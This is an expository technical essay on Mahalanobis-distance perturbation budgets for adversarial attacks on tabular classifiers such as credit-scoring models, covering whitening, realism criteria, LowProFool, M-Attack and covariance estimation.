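# Mahalanobis distance as a limit on adversarial changes to tabular records, and whether it keeps them realistic

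## Adversarial examples in tabular records, and what makes a record realistic

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a machine-learning classifier misclassify it. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that a carefully chosen change to a photograph, too small for a person to see, could switch a neural network's answer almost at will.

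Most research since then has concerned images, but banks and security firms mostly classify tabular data, where each input is a row of named values, such as a loan application, a card transaction, or a list of properties of a program file. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (Ballet, Renard et al., 2019) describes a bank customer who faces rejection by an automated loan model and enters false information to get the money. Any study of such attacks needs a limit on how much of the record the customer may change, and by how much. Some researchers set that limit with the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a change as larger when the values involved vary little in the real data or when the change goes against their correlations. They hope this will keep attacked records realistic, which can mean several different things.

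### A loan classifier and an attack on it

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), or German Credit, is a common test bed. It has 20 features for each of 1,000 borrowers and labels each borrower a good or bad credit risk. Loan durations run from 4 to 72 months and amounts from 250 to 18,424 Deutschmarks, according to *German Credit data set*, a description by the Granada research group SCI2S. The repository's *South German Credit* (2019) corrects coding errors in the older version and states that the amounts are an unknown monotonic transformation of the real ones. A larger number still means a larger loan, but dividing an amount by the loan's duration does not give the real monthly instalment.

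One row of this table is a record, x. Some of its values are categories, and a classifier that does arithmetic needs numbers. One-hot encoding gives each category its own column, then puts a 1 in the column for the record's category and 0 in the others. Checking-account status has four codes (overdrawn, 0 to 200 marks, 200 or more, no account), so the status of an applicant with 150 marks becomes (0, 1, 0, 0). *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) uses this encoding instead of numbering the categories in a single column, because numbering imposes an order on them and so distorts distances. The encoding turned 15 categorical features of German Credit into 58 columns.

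An attack adds a perturbation δ to a record x, which gives the attacked record x' = x + δ. Researchers define success differently. Ballet and colleagues require the classifier's answer to change, f(x') ≠ f(x), while He and colleagues require it to be wrong, f(x') ≠ y, where y is the true label. Under the second definition, an attack that flips every answer also corrects the classifier's mistakes, so its success rate is no higher than the classifier's accuracy. This may explain why the best attacks on German Credit in He and colleagues' experiments succeeded about 81 percent of the time, on classifiers that were right about 80 percent of the time.

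With no limit on δ the attacker could simply submit somebody else's application. A perturbation budget ε caps its size, and the usual measures of size are the L-p norms:

- L0 counts the entries of δ that are not zero.
- L1 adds up the absolute changes, |δ₁| + … + |δ_d|.
- L2 is Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²).
- L-infinity is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|.

The L-p ball around a record is the set of all perturbations whose L-p norm is at most ε. It is round for L2 and a box for L-infinity.

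The standard way to search the ball is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one round of it, for the L-infinity case, as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL) )

where L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. A round has three steps.

1. Compute the gradient ∇ₓL, which gives, for every column, the direction that makes the answer worse.
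2. Move the record a small distance α that way.
3. If the total perturbation has left the ball, return it to the nearest allowed point. This is the projection, Π.

Suppose two columns have been rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the budget is 0.1, and the perturbation after the second step is (−0.09, 0.12). Its Euclidean length is 0.15, so an L2 projection shrinks it by a third, to (−0.06, 0.08). An L-infinity projection only clips the second entry, giving (−0.09, 0.10). The gradient carries no information about borrowers, only about the classifier, so in this plain form of the attack only the projection could keep the record realistic, and whether it does depends on the shape of the ball.

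### Why the ball suits pixels better than records

Pixels share one unit and one range. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) justified the L-infinity limit by arguing that, because digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range, a sensible classifier should ignore a perturbation whose every entry is smaller than that. Mądry and colleagues say that for images they choose the allowed set to capture perceptual similarity. The L-infinity ball is meant to contain images that a person would not see as different from the original, whether or not those images are likely to occur. Goodfellow and colleagues describe adversarial images as points without high probability under the data distribution.

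The features of a tabular record don't share a unit. If a loan increases by 400 marks and 6 months, the L2 norm of the change is 400.04, so the six months barely affect it. In *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal*, Mathov, Levy and colleagues (2020) worked with a set of customers' loan requests whose smallest and largest values are about a billion apart, and concluded that differences of scale compromise L1, L2 and L-infinity. They used L0 instead, which counts the changed features. L0 doesn't depend on units, but it does little to keep records realistic, since changing a single value can make a record impossible. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a study of cybersecurity classifiers, notes that changing only a few features of network traffic does not make an attack realistic, because packet counts restrict the possible ratio of bytes to packets.

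A more common fix is to rescale the columns. If duration and amount both run from 0 to 1, an L-infinity limit of 0.1 allows changes of up to 6.8 months and 1,817 marks. These at least seem comparable, but two problems remain.

One problem is categorical features. Switching a one-hot encoded feature from one category to another flips two columns, which is a change of 1 in L-infinity and √2 in L2, and L0 counts it as two changes although only one feature changed. A smaller budget can leave the columns at values such as (0.1, 0.9, 0, 0). *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payment card that is partly Visa and partly Mastercard. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) lists the ways a one-hot group can be invalid: a value other than 0 or 1, more than one active column, or none. Both papers describe the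 same repair, which sets the largest column to 1 and the rest to 0. But with an L-infinity budget under 0.5, the original category's column stays above 0.5 and the others stay below it, so the repair always restores the original category. An attack with that budget therefore cannot produce a valid change of category. This is consistent with the finding by He and colleagues that PGD with a budget of 0.3 never altered sex, race or marital status in their data.

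L-p norms also ignore correlations between features. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a credit application, where the number of dependents is correlated with age. In the German Credit data, according to the paper's supplementary material (2021), the strongest positive correlation is 0.62, between loan amount and duration. Raising both by one standard deviation has the same L-p norm, for every p, as raising the amount and cutting the duration by one standard deviation each, even though only the first change follows the correlation.

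Raising one feature and lowering the other is about twice as unusual in the data as raising both, although the ball admits both changes. With the features measured in standard deviations and a correlation of 0.62, their sum has variance 2(1 + 0.62) = 3.24 and their difference has variance 2(1 − 0.62) = 0.76. Raising both features by one standard deviation moves the sum by 2, which is 1.1 of its standard deviations. Raising one and lowering the other by the same amount moves the difference by 2, which is 2.3 of its standard deviations.

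Erdemir and colleagues write that uniform perturbations "would" break this relation. It is safer to say they "can", because the ball also contains directions that preserve the relation, and the attack's direction depends on the gradient. Their other example, a correlation of −0.31 between checking-account status and credit risk, is an odd choice because credit risk is the label in this data set, and an attacker does not change the label.

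### Three senses of realism

People who call an attacked record realistic may mean that it is statistically plausible, valid, or feasible. A record is statistically plausible if it is about as probable under the real data distribution as ordinary records are. It is valid if it obeys the rules for its features, such as whole numbers for counts, one category per group, and totals that add up. It is feasible if a real attacker could bring about the changed values.

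These can easily differ. An applicant aged 35, for example, might want to borrow 3,000 marks over 24 months and have a past repayment delay on file.

- The applicant asks for 18,000 marks over 4 months. Both numbers lie inside the range of the data, no rule forbids the pair, and anyone can ask for it. But it sets nearly the largest amount against the shortest duration, hard against the correlation, so the record fails statistical plausibility alone.
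- The applicant asks for 24.5 months. Nothing stops a person from writing that on a form, and a smooth curve fitted to the durations puts 24.5 about as high as 24. The column takes whole months only, so the record fails validity alone.
- The credit history changes from "delay in paying off in the past" to "existing credits paid back duly till now". That is a legal code and an ordinary thing to find in a file. The bank keeps the file, though, and the applicant cannot edit it, so the record fails feasibility alone.

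Mathov and colleagues supply a formal version with two conditions. An attacked record is consistent if

P(X = x' | y) > τ

that is, if its probability given its class y exceeds a threshold τ. (They write the threshold as ε, which would clash with the budget.) It is feasible if x'ᵢ = xᵢ for every i in I, where I is the set of immutable features, those an attacker cannot change in real life: a patient's blood type, a customer's past transactions.

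The consistency condition concerns the record's own class. An application can look normal for a good borrower and still be very unlikely for a bad one, and an attacker who wants the loan has a strong incentive to make the application look like a good borrower's.

The condition also treats validity as a matter of probability. The inconsistent records in their paper include a person with a fractional number of children and a person who dies before being born. Such records have probability zero under the true distribution, so any positive threshold rules them out. But nobody has the true distribution. Mathov and colleagues say the probability is not trivial to calculate and suggest approximating it, and an approximation may be smooth where the true distribution has gaps, as with the 24.5 months above. A record can therefore pass an estimated test of plausibility and still break a rule, which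 is a good reason to keep separate names for validity and plausibility.

Their feasibility condition treats each feature as either frozen or free, so it cannot represent a value that an attacker can change only slightly or only upwards. In their intensive-care data, 81 of the 126 features are frozen.

The vocabulary is a trap for anyone who reads across papers, because "feasible" has a different meaning in each of these three.

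| | Statistical plausibility | Validity | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathov and colleagues | consistency | also consistency | feasibility |
| Zeng and colleagues | no separate term | feasibility | capability |
| He and colleagues | deviation | feasibility (value ranges), feature interdependency | immutability |

Zeng and colleagues measured how validity and feasibility differ in practice. They attacked a neural network on public credit and fraud data and counted the attacks that changed the prediction without breaking any rule, averaged over three runs. On one set of online card transactions, repairing the one-hot groups during the attack raised the count from 0 to 93.7. Freezing the fields that a fraudster cannot change then cut it to 4.3, because the classifier relied on those fields.

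Loans from the platform Lending Club showed the opposite pattern. Running a plain attack and discarding the invalid records left 3.7 successes. Forcing the instalment to match the loan's amount, rate and term at every step gave 2,071.0 successes, and also freezing the fields that a borrower should not be able to change gave 2,832.3. The published ratios imply that the network changed its prediction about 2,830 times in each of the last two set-ups. Freezing the fields therefore most likely helped by keeping the attack from breaking rules among them, since it did not make the attack better at fooling the network.

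Imperceptibility is a separate property from realism, and it depends on who checks the record. Ballet and colleagues imagine a bank expert who checks the few features that matter most, such as income. Their attack avoids those features and concentrates the change on ones the expert would ignore; they give the number of pets as an example. Its perturbations were on average 1.7 times as large in plain L2 as those of DeepFool, a standard attack built for images, and were smaller only when each feature was weighted by its importance. A large change can therefore escape notice, and so would the doctored credit history, although no applicant could produce it. Where software screens every transaction, there may be no human reviewer to fool, but a simple rule check can still reject an invalid record before it reaches the classifier.

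He and colleagues broaden "imperceptibility" to include seven properties, which together cover all three senses of realism. In one case from their experiments, the DeepFool attack did badly on every count. It altered a record from COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, turning an 80-year-old man with no prior offences into an 18-year-old with 38. It also changed his race, but left his age category at "Greater than 45".

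He et al. use Mahalanobis distance to measure deviation after an attack is over. Erdemir et al. use it instead of the L-p norm to limit the changes an attack can make, and argue that the attacked records then have feature correlations similar to those of the original data. In both uses, the distance depends on the data only through a covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair of features. That matrix does not contain the loan formula or the list of fields an applicant fills in. Which of the three properties does a bound on Mahalanobis distance ensure: statistical plausibility, validity or feasibility?

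## The Mahalanobis distance as a perturbation budget

A Mahalanobis budget replaces the L-p norm of δ with a length that depends on how the data vary. The statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced the underlying distance in 1936. For two records a and b it is

d(a, b) = √( (a − b)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − b) )

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the data. An attacked record differs from its original by δ, so the record-to-record distance is √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ). The budget keeps this number, the Mahalanobis length of δ, at or below ε.

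If no two features correlate, Σ holds only variances, and the formula divides each change by its feature's standard deviation before taking the Euclidean length. Units cancel, so a loan amount in thousands of marks gives the same answer as one in marks. Correlations add cross terms. For two standardised features, which have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with correlation ρ,

δᵀΣ⁻¹δ = (δ₁² − 2ρδ₁δ₂ + δ₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

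When ρ is positive, the middle term shortens a change that moves both features in the same direction and lengthens one that moves them in opposite directions.

| Change δ | Euclidean length | Mahalanobis length, ρ = 0.62 | Mahalanobis length, ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| (1, −1) | 1.41 | 2.29 | 6.32 |
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.27 | 3.20 |

Loan amount and duration have a correlation of 0.62 in the German Credit dataset. An L2 budget of 1.5 allows the first two changes, while a Mahalanobis budget of 1.5 allows only the one that raises amount and duration together.

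In the last row, raising the amount alone has a length of 1.27, which is more than raising the amount and the duration together. A second change can only add length in L2, but it can reduce the Mahalanobis length. When the amount rises by one standard deviation, the length is smallest, at exactly 1, if the duration rises by ρ standard deviations, as a linear regression would predict. So an applicant with a budget of 1 can raise the amount by one standard deviation if the duration rises by 0.62 standard deviations. If the duration has to stay the same, the limit for the amount falls to 0.785 standard deviations, and with a correlation of 0.95 it would fall to 0.31.

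With any number of features, feature i can move by at most εσᵢ, where σᵢ is its standard deviation. If every other feature stays fixed, the limit is εσᵢ√(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the feature's variance that a linear regression on the others explains. An attacker who controls only a few fields may therefore be limited to changes much smaller than εσᵢ.

### From ellipsoid to sphere

The changes that fit the budget form an ellipsoid around the record. Its axes point along the eigenvectors of Σ, and the data's components along these directions are uncorrelated. Each axis has a half-length of ε times the data's standard deviation in that direction. For two standardised features with a positive correlation ρ, the long axis runs along (1, 1) and the short one along (1, −1), with half-lengths ε√(1 + ρ) and ε√(1 − ρ). These half-lengths are 1.27ε and 0.62ε when ρ is 0.62, and 1.40ε and 0.22ε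 when ρ is 0.95.

An L2 ball of radius 1 extends beyond the ellipsoid along the short axis, where its furthest point has a Mahalanobis length of 1.62 at the lower correlation and 4.47 at the higher one. In the theoretical model of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), the damage that an L2-bounded adversary does corresponds to a misalignment between the L2 metric and the Mahalanobis metric of the data. Intuitively, a classifier can usefully rely on a direction in which the classes differ only slightly, as long as the data vary even less in it. A step that is small in L2 can then move a record from one class to the other.

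Whitening is a change of coordinates that turns the ellipsoid into a sphere. It extends ordinary standardising, as Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, explain: standardising gives every feature a variance of 1 and leaves the correlations in place, whereas whitening removes them too. It multiplies each record by a matrix W that satisfies

WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

The Euclidean length of a whitened change is then its Mahalanobis length, because ‖Wδ‖² = δᵀWᵀWδ = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ.

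One way to whiten loan amount and duration is to measure their sum and difference, each in its own standard deviations, as in the earlier comparison. The change (1, 1) becomes (1.11, 0) and the change (1, −1) becomes (0, 2.29), with the same lengths as in the table.

There are infinitely many other choices of W, since any rotation of whitened data is still white. Kessy and colleagues compare five of them, including a symmetric one, Σ^(−1/2), and one from the Cholesky factorisation, which splits a matrix into a triangular matrix and its transpose. The choice doesn't affect the Mahalanobis distance, because rotation preserves Euclidean length, but it does affect an L-infinity norm applied after whitening. For example, the largest entry of the whitened (1, 1) is 1.11 under the sum-and-difference version and 0.79 under the symmetric version.

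### Other weights in the same constraint

Erdemir and colleagues place the Mahalanobis budget inside a more general constraint:

‖Ωδ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Ω is a square matrix that the researcher chooses. If Ω is the identity matrix, the budget is the plain L-p ball. The Mahalanobis budget requires p = 2 and a whitening matrix Ω, with ΩᵀΩ = Σ⁻¹.

The paper factors Σ⁻¹ as UᵀU and then sets Ω = Uᵀ, which looks like a slip. ΩᵀΩ is then UUᵀ, which equals Σ⁻¹ only if U commutes with its transpose, as a symmetric U does. Suppose the correlation is 0.62 and U is the upper-triangular factor. Then Ω = Uᵀ gives a unit change in the first feature a length of 1.50 and a unit change in the second a length of 1.00, when both should be 1.27. Swapping the two columns of the table would swap these lengths. The slip may be only in the notation, since Kessy and colleagues write the Cholesky factorisation as Σ⁻¹ = LLᵀ, and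 for that factor the transpose Lᵀ is the correct matrix.

A diagonal Ω gives each feature its own weight Ωᵢᵢ and ignores correlations between features. If only feature i changes, it can move by up to ε/Ωᵢᵢ, so features with larger weights can move less. The most familiar weight is 1/σᵢ, the inverse of the feature's standard deviation, which gives the Mahalanobis distance with all correlations set to zero. *Raw-Curve Quantum Fingerprints* (2026), a study of device authentication, bounds its attacks this way, scaling the budget with each feature's standard deviation in the training set. It also uses the Mahalanobis distance as an objective in one attack, where the adversary minimises the distance to the device it wants to impersonate, under an L2 limit on the change.

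Erdemir and colleagues try two other diagonal weights, both of which allow larger changes to important features. One is proportional to 1/|ρᵢᵧ|, where ρᵢᵧ is the Pearson correlation between feature i and the label. The other is proportional to 1/|sᵢ|, where sᵢ is the feature's Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much the feature contributes to the classifier's output.

Their fourth option is a mask for features that an attacker can't change. They describe it as an identity matrix whose diagonal stays non-zero only for the features open to attack. If this matrix is the weight Ω in ‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε, its zeros leave changes to the masked features unlimited instead of forbidding them. Freezing a feature takes an infinite weight, or a mask that multiplies δ itself. They presumably mean the latter, since they also write that the perturbations apply only to the unmasked features.

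LowProFool, the attack by Ballet and colleagues, pushes the other way. It looks for a perturbation that minimises

L(x + δ, t) + λ‖v ⊙ δ‖

where t is the class the attacker wants, L is the classifier's loss for that class, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The weights v are the absolute Pearson correlations |ρᵢᵧ|, rescaled to a unit vector. The attack works as follows.

1. Start from δ = 0 and move δ a small step down the gradient of the whole expression.
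2. Clip every feature of the attacked record to the range that the feature has in the data.
3. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds, then return whichever attacked record changed the classifier's answer with the smallest weighted length.

For two features whose correlations with the label are 0.4 and 0.1, LowProFool's weights are 0.97 and 0.24, while Erdemir and colleagues' Pearson weights are 0.24 and 0.97. LowProFool therefore penalizes changes more heavily in the feature that is more correlated with the label, and Erdemir and colleagues' constraint does the reverse.

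Each choice fits its purpose. Ballet and colleagues want to get past an expert who checks the important fields. Erdemir and colleagues want training perturbations for a defence, and they follow the intuition that more important features should have larger radii, which makes sense if an attacker will target the features the classifier relies on. Their Pearson weights were not consistently the best defence against LowProFool, which uses the same correlations. They call this surprising, but it is less so given that the two sets of weights are reciprocals.

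| Weighting | Weight on feature i | Gives the most room to features that |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse spread | 1/σᵢ | vary widely in the data |
| Pearson, Erdemir and colleagues | proportional to 1/\|ρᵢᵧ\| | correlate strongly with the label |
| Shapley, Erdemir and colleagues | proportional to 1/\|sᵢ\| | contribute much to the classifier's output |
| LowProFool, Ballet and colleagues | proportional to \|ρᵢᵧ\| | correlate weakly with the label |

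LowProFool's term is also a penalty rather than a budget. The factor λ sets the trade-off between keeping the perturbation's weighted length small and reaching the target class, and only the clipping limits the total. On German Credit the average weighted length was 0.039, well below the average weighted distance between a record and its nearest neighbour, 0.091. On a similar set of Australian credit applications it was 0.21, nearly four times the corresponding distance of 0.055. A hard budget would have rejected many of those attacks and lowered their success rate from the reported 97 percent.

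The weights based on the label (ρᵢᵧ) or the classifier (sᵢ) do little to keep records statistically plausible, because they contain no information about which combinations of amount and duration borrowers ask for. Inverse spread captures part of that information, but only the full covariance matrix captures how pairs of features vary together.

### The strongest attack inside the ellipsoid

An attacker wants the largest rise in the loss that the budget permits. Near the original record the loss is approximately linear, so that a change δ raises it by gᵀδ, where g is the gradient. Whitening makes the problem easy:

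1. Write u = Wδ, so that δ = W⁻¹u and the budget becomes ‖u‖ ≤ ε, an ordinary sphere.
2. The rise in the loss is gᵀW⁻¹u. On a sphere the best u points along (W⁻¹)ᵀg and has length ε.
3. Convert back to the original features. Since W⁻¹(W⁻¹)ᵀ = Σ, the best change is

δ* = εΣg / √(gᵀΣg)

and it raises the loss by ε√(gᵀΣg).

The factor Σ brings in the correlations. If the classifier relies only on the loan amount, so g = (1, 0), and the correlation with duration is 0.62, the best change is ε(1, 0.62). This change also raises the duration, even though the classifier ignores it, because a given increase in the loan amount produces a smaller Mahalanobis distance when the duration rises too.

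Optimisation textbooks have the same result in other terms. The lecture slides *Unconstrained minimization*, from a 2009 MIT course on convex optimisation, give the steepest-descent direction as −P⁻¹∇f when the length of a step v is √(vᵀPv). Setting P = Σ⁻¹ makes this direction −Σ∇f. The slides also describe steepest descent with this length as ordinary gradient descent after a change of variables, which here is whitening.

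For a linear classifier, the approximation is exact. In *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) study linear classifiers with weights θ, where a matrix Σᵥ governs the size of attacks. They interpret ε as the strength beyond which someone could identify the attack. The worst attack lowers the classifier's margin by ε√(θᵀΣᵥθ), up to a scaling factor for the number of features. They keep Σᵥ separate from the covariance of the data, so they can study what happens when the two differ. In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) use the same family of norms because it separates the effects of a perturbation on different features.

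When the attack matrix is the data's own covariance matrix, √(θᵀΣθ) is the standard deviation of the classifier's score across the data. A Mahalanobis budget of ε then lets an attacker move any linear classifier's score by up to ε standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed around the decision threshold, a budget of 1 is enough to flip 68 percent of records. A linear classifier can resist such an attack only if few of its scores lie within ε standard deviations of the threshold.

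Erdemir and colleagues' search adds a multiple of the raw gradient g to δ, as plain PGD does, instead of taking the step δ*. If ‖Ωδ‖ then exceeds ε, the search multiplies δ by ε/‖Ωδ‖. This rescaling gives the nearest allowed point for an L2 ball, but for an ellipsoid the nearest point usually lies in a somewhat different direction, so a true projection would also change the direction of δ.

The difference is clearest on a linear model. The gradient g is the same everywhere, so an attack that starts from δ = 0 adds up multiples of g and rescales them, and δ points along g however many rounds it runs. The covariance matrix changes the perturbation's length but not its direction. In the example with g = (1, 0), the rule ends at (0.785ε, 0) and gains 0.785ε, while the exact step gains ε. With a correlation of 0.95, the rule would gain only 0.31ε.

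For two standardised features with that correlation, the rule loses the most gain when g = (1, 0), and it matches the exact step when g points along an axis of the ellipsoid. The loss can be larger with many features. By Kantorovich's inequality, if the variance in the data's widest direction is 100 times that in its narrowest, the rule can achieve as little as 20 percent of the best gain.

This matters for Erdemir and colleagues' argument that the constraint keeps feature correlations in attacked records similar to those in the original data. Under their rule, a Mahalanobis attack on a linear model moves each record in the same direction as a plain L2 attack. If the L2 attack raises the amount and leaves the duration unchanged, the Mahalanobis attack does the same but moves the record a different distance. Their experiments use neural networks, whose gradients vary with the input, so shrinking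 the perturbation does affect the point at which the next gradient is computed. That influence is indirect, and there is little reason to expect it to have the same effect as the factor Σ.

Multiplying the gradient by Σ before adding it to δ fixes this. Shrinking δ is then the correct projection, because the procedure is plain L2 PGD in whitened coordinates. The exact optimum already appears in Erdemir and colleagues' supplementary material, where a proof about certifying classifiers uses ε‖Ω⁻¹ψ‖ as the most that a linear function with coefficients ψ can gain. This equals ε√(ψᵀΣψ) when Ω is symmetric and p = 2.

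The factor Σ also removes a dependence on units. The raw gradient changes with the scale of each column, which is one reason to standardise the features first, as Erdemir and colleagues do. Without standardisation, switching the loan amount from marks to thousands of marks would make the raw-gradient step in the amount a million times as large relative to the other features.

### The choices hidden in Σ

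The true covariance matrix is unknown, so researchers have to estimate it, and the estimate determines which changes a budget of ε allows. Erdemir and colleagues list a precomputed covariance matrix among their assumptions.

The researcher first has to choose which records to compute the covariance from. Erdemir and colleagues try two versions, one using all the training data and one using only the class that the attacker wants to join, such as good borrowers or harmless files. The README of their code, as reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, lists a stored matrix for each. Erdemir and colleagues say the single-class version leads perturbations towards the target class. But a covariance matrix doesn't contain the class's mean, and δ and −δ always have the same Mahalanobis length. The single-class version can therefore allow larger changes in directions in which good borrowers vary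 more, but it allows equally large changes towards good borrowers and away from them.

Pooling the classes, however, does shorten the Mahalanobis distance between them, because the pooled covariance includes the gap between the class means as well as the spread within each class. If a feature has a standard deviation of 1 within each class, the class means are 2 apart, and 30 percent of the borrowers are bad, as in German Credit, the pooled variance is 1 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 2² = 1.84. The distance from one mean to the other is then 1.47 with the pooled matrix, compared with 2 with a single-class matrix.

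Outliers can loosen the budget, because variances and covariances are averages of squares and products, which extreme records affect strongly. In 1,000 records of two standardised features with correlation 0.62, adding one record at (10, −10) lowers the estimated correlation to about 0.47. The Mahalanobis length of (1, −1) falls from 2.29 to 1.86, so the budget allows larger changes that go against the correlation, which it was meant to restrict. Robust estimators reduce this effect by giving extreme records less weight or leaving them out, but they may also discard rare, real customers.

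Small samples cause the opposite problem. A covariance matrix for d features has d(d + 1)/2 separate entries, or 2.8 million for the 2,381 features of EMBER, the malware data set that Erdemir and colleagues use. EMBER has 600,000 labelled training samples from which to estimate them, but many tabular data sets are far smaller. Suppose a data set has 200 records and 50 uncorrelated features, each with a true variance of 1. Random-matrix theory predicts that the estimated variance will range from about 0.25 in some directions to about 2.25 in others. Changes of equal size in those directions would differ threefold in Mahalanobis length solely because of sampling error. If there are no more records than features, the estimated variance is zero in some directions and the estimated Σ has no inverse.

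Near-duplicate features cause similar trouble even in large samples. If two columns correlate at 0.99, the change (1, −1) has a length of 14.1, and at 0.999 it has a length of 44.7. Some penalty for separating the columns is desirable, since two nearly identical columns should move together. But the size of the penalty depends on the third decimal of their correlation, which rounding or a few typing errors can change.

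Σ has no inverse if one column exactly duplicates another, or if the data include one-hot columns, which always add up to 1. The pseudo-inverse is a common workaround, but it is risky here because it gives zero weight to any direction in which the data never vary. Changes that no real record shows then add nothing to the distance. The step δ* avoids this problem because it uses Σ rather than its inverse, so it never moves a record in a direction with no variance.

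The usual remedy for small samples and near-duplicates is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated matrix with a simpler one:

Σ_λ = (1 − λ)Σ̂ + λD

Here Σ̂ is the estimate, D contains only its variances, and λ lies between 0 and 1. Any positive λ makes the matrix invertible as long as every feature varies. With λ = 0.1, a correlation of 0.99 becomes 0.89 and the length of (1, −1) drops from 14.1 to 4.3, so the length no longer depends heavily on the correlation's third decimal.

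Shrinkage weakens real correlations along with spurious ones. The same λ reduces a correlation of 0.62 to 0.56 and the length of (1, −1) from 2.29 to 2.13. At λ = 1 no correlations remain, and the budget is the inverse-spread weighting. Researchers can choose the λ whose matrix best fits held-out records. But this measures the fit to ordinary records, while an attacker looks for the directions in which the estimate is most wrong.

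## Extending the distance to categorical features

The budgets above apply to numerical features, but most tabular records also have categorical features, and an applicant can lie about an occupation as easily as an income. In *Towards Generating Adversarial Examples on Mixed-type Data*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) define a Mahalanobis distance that covers both kinds of feature and use it in an attack called M-Attack. They give the example of an 18-year-old loan applicant whose family status an attacker changes from "child" to "parent". Few 18-year-old applicants are parents, so an expert or an anomaly detector could flag the record as unusual.

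### How M-Attack searches

M-Attack assumes that the attacker knows the classifier's architecture and parameters. It looks for the attacked record with the largest loss under three restrictions:

- The L1 norm of the numerical changes is at most ε₁.
- At most ε₂ categorical features change.
- The mixed Mahalanobis distance between the attacked record and the original stays small.

Gradient search is hard to apply to categorical features because a gradient gives the effect of a small change, and there is no small change from "child" to "parent". M-Attack instead gives each categorical feature a probability distribution over its categories. It starts with all the probability on the original category and shifts it towards categories that raise the expected loss. Because probabilities can change by small amounts, the attack can update them together with the numerical features. Each round has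 three steps.

1. Change the numerical features in the direction that raises the objective most for a given L1 length. This direction usually involves only the feature with the steepest gradient, which tends to keep the perturbation sparse.
2. Move the category probabilities up their own gradient. To get that gradient, the attack uses Gumbel-softmax, a technique that replaces a random draw of a category with a smooth approximation.
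3. Return the numerical changes to the L1 ball and the probabilities to a valid distribution.

After a fixed number of rounds, M-Attack draws several sets of categories from the final distributions and keeps the set with the highest objective value. *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack & Adversarial Training* (2022) describes the same kind of search on purely categorical data.

Both attacks replace the number of changed categories with a smooth sum. Each feature contributes −log π, where π is the probability of its original category. A feature with a 10 percent chance of changing adds 0.105, close to its expected contribution to the count. A feature with a 99 percent chance adds 4.6, although it can add at most 1 to the count. M-Attack penalises the sum when it exceeds a threshold, so it enforces the limit on categories only approximately.

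The third restriction also becomes a penalty. M-Attack maximises

L(x') − λ · δᵀΣ_M⁻¹δ

where L is the classifier's loss and Σ_M is a covariance matrix for all the columns, numerical and one-hot. Xu and colleagues leave out the square root, so their mixed distance is the square of the usual one.

Like LowProFool's penalty, this one discourages distance but does not cap it. Suppose only numerical features change and the loss is linear with gradient g. Without the L1 limit, the best perturbation would be Σg/(2λ), in the same direction as the best one under a Mahalanobis budget. Its Mahalanobis length is √(gᵀΣg)/(2λ), so doubling the gradient doubles the distance. Two records attacked with the same λ can therefore end up at very different distances from their originals. For categorical features, switching a category improves the objective whenever it raises the loss by more than λ times the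 squared distance of the switch.

### The generalised covariance matrix

Xu and colleagues compute Σ_M with the ordinary covariance formula. They put the numerical and one-hot columns side by side, subtract each column's mean to get a table X̃, and compute X̃ᵀX̃/(N − 1), where N is the number of records.

- For two numerical columns, the entry is their covariance.
- For a numerical column and a category column, it is N₀N₁(m₁ − m₀) / (N(N − 1)). N₁ records have the category and N₀ do not, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of the numerical feature in those two groups. The entry is positive if records in the category have higher values.
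- For two category columns, it is (N₁₁N₀₀ − N₁₀N₀₁) / (N(N − 1)). N₁₁ counts the records with both categories, N₀₀ those with neither, and the other two those with exactly one. The entry is positive if the categories occur together more often than chance would predict.

The paper prints the last two formulas with the subtractions reversed. The error is clear when a category column is paired with itself, because N₁₀ and N₀₁ are then zero and the printed formula gives a negative variance. It doesn't affect code that computes X̃ᵀX̃ directly, but anyone who used the printed formulas to fill in the matrix entry by entry would get the wrong values.

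### What a change of category costs

The distance between two categories depends on how common they are. Consider a categorical feature that is uncorrelated with every other feature, and let p be the list of its category frequencies. The covariance matrix of its one-hot columns, as van de Velden, Iodice D'Enza and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased mixed variables distance*, write it, is

Σ = D − ppᵀ

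where D is a diagonal matrix of the frequencies. A switch from category a to category b puts −1 in column a of δ and +1 in column b. Its squared distance follows in two steps.

1. Find a vector v for which Σv = δ. The vector with −1/p(a) in position a, 1/p(b) in position b and zeros elsewhere works, because Dv = δ and pᵀv = −1 + 1 = 0.
2. Multiply by δ. The squared distance is δᵀv = 1/p(a) + 1/p(b).

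The matrix Σ has no inverse, but every v that satisfies the first step gives the same answer in the second.

When a feature has two categories, each with a frequency of 50 percent, a switch between them has a squared distance of 4, or a distance of 2, the same as moving an uncorrelated numerical feature by two standard deviations. This is the smallest distance a switch can have. If one of the two categories instead has a frequency of 1 percent, the squared distance is 100 + 1.01, or about 101, and the distance is about 10.

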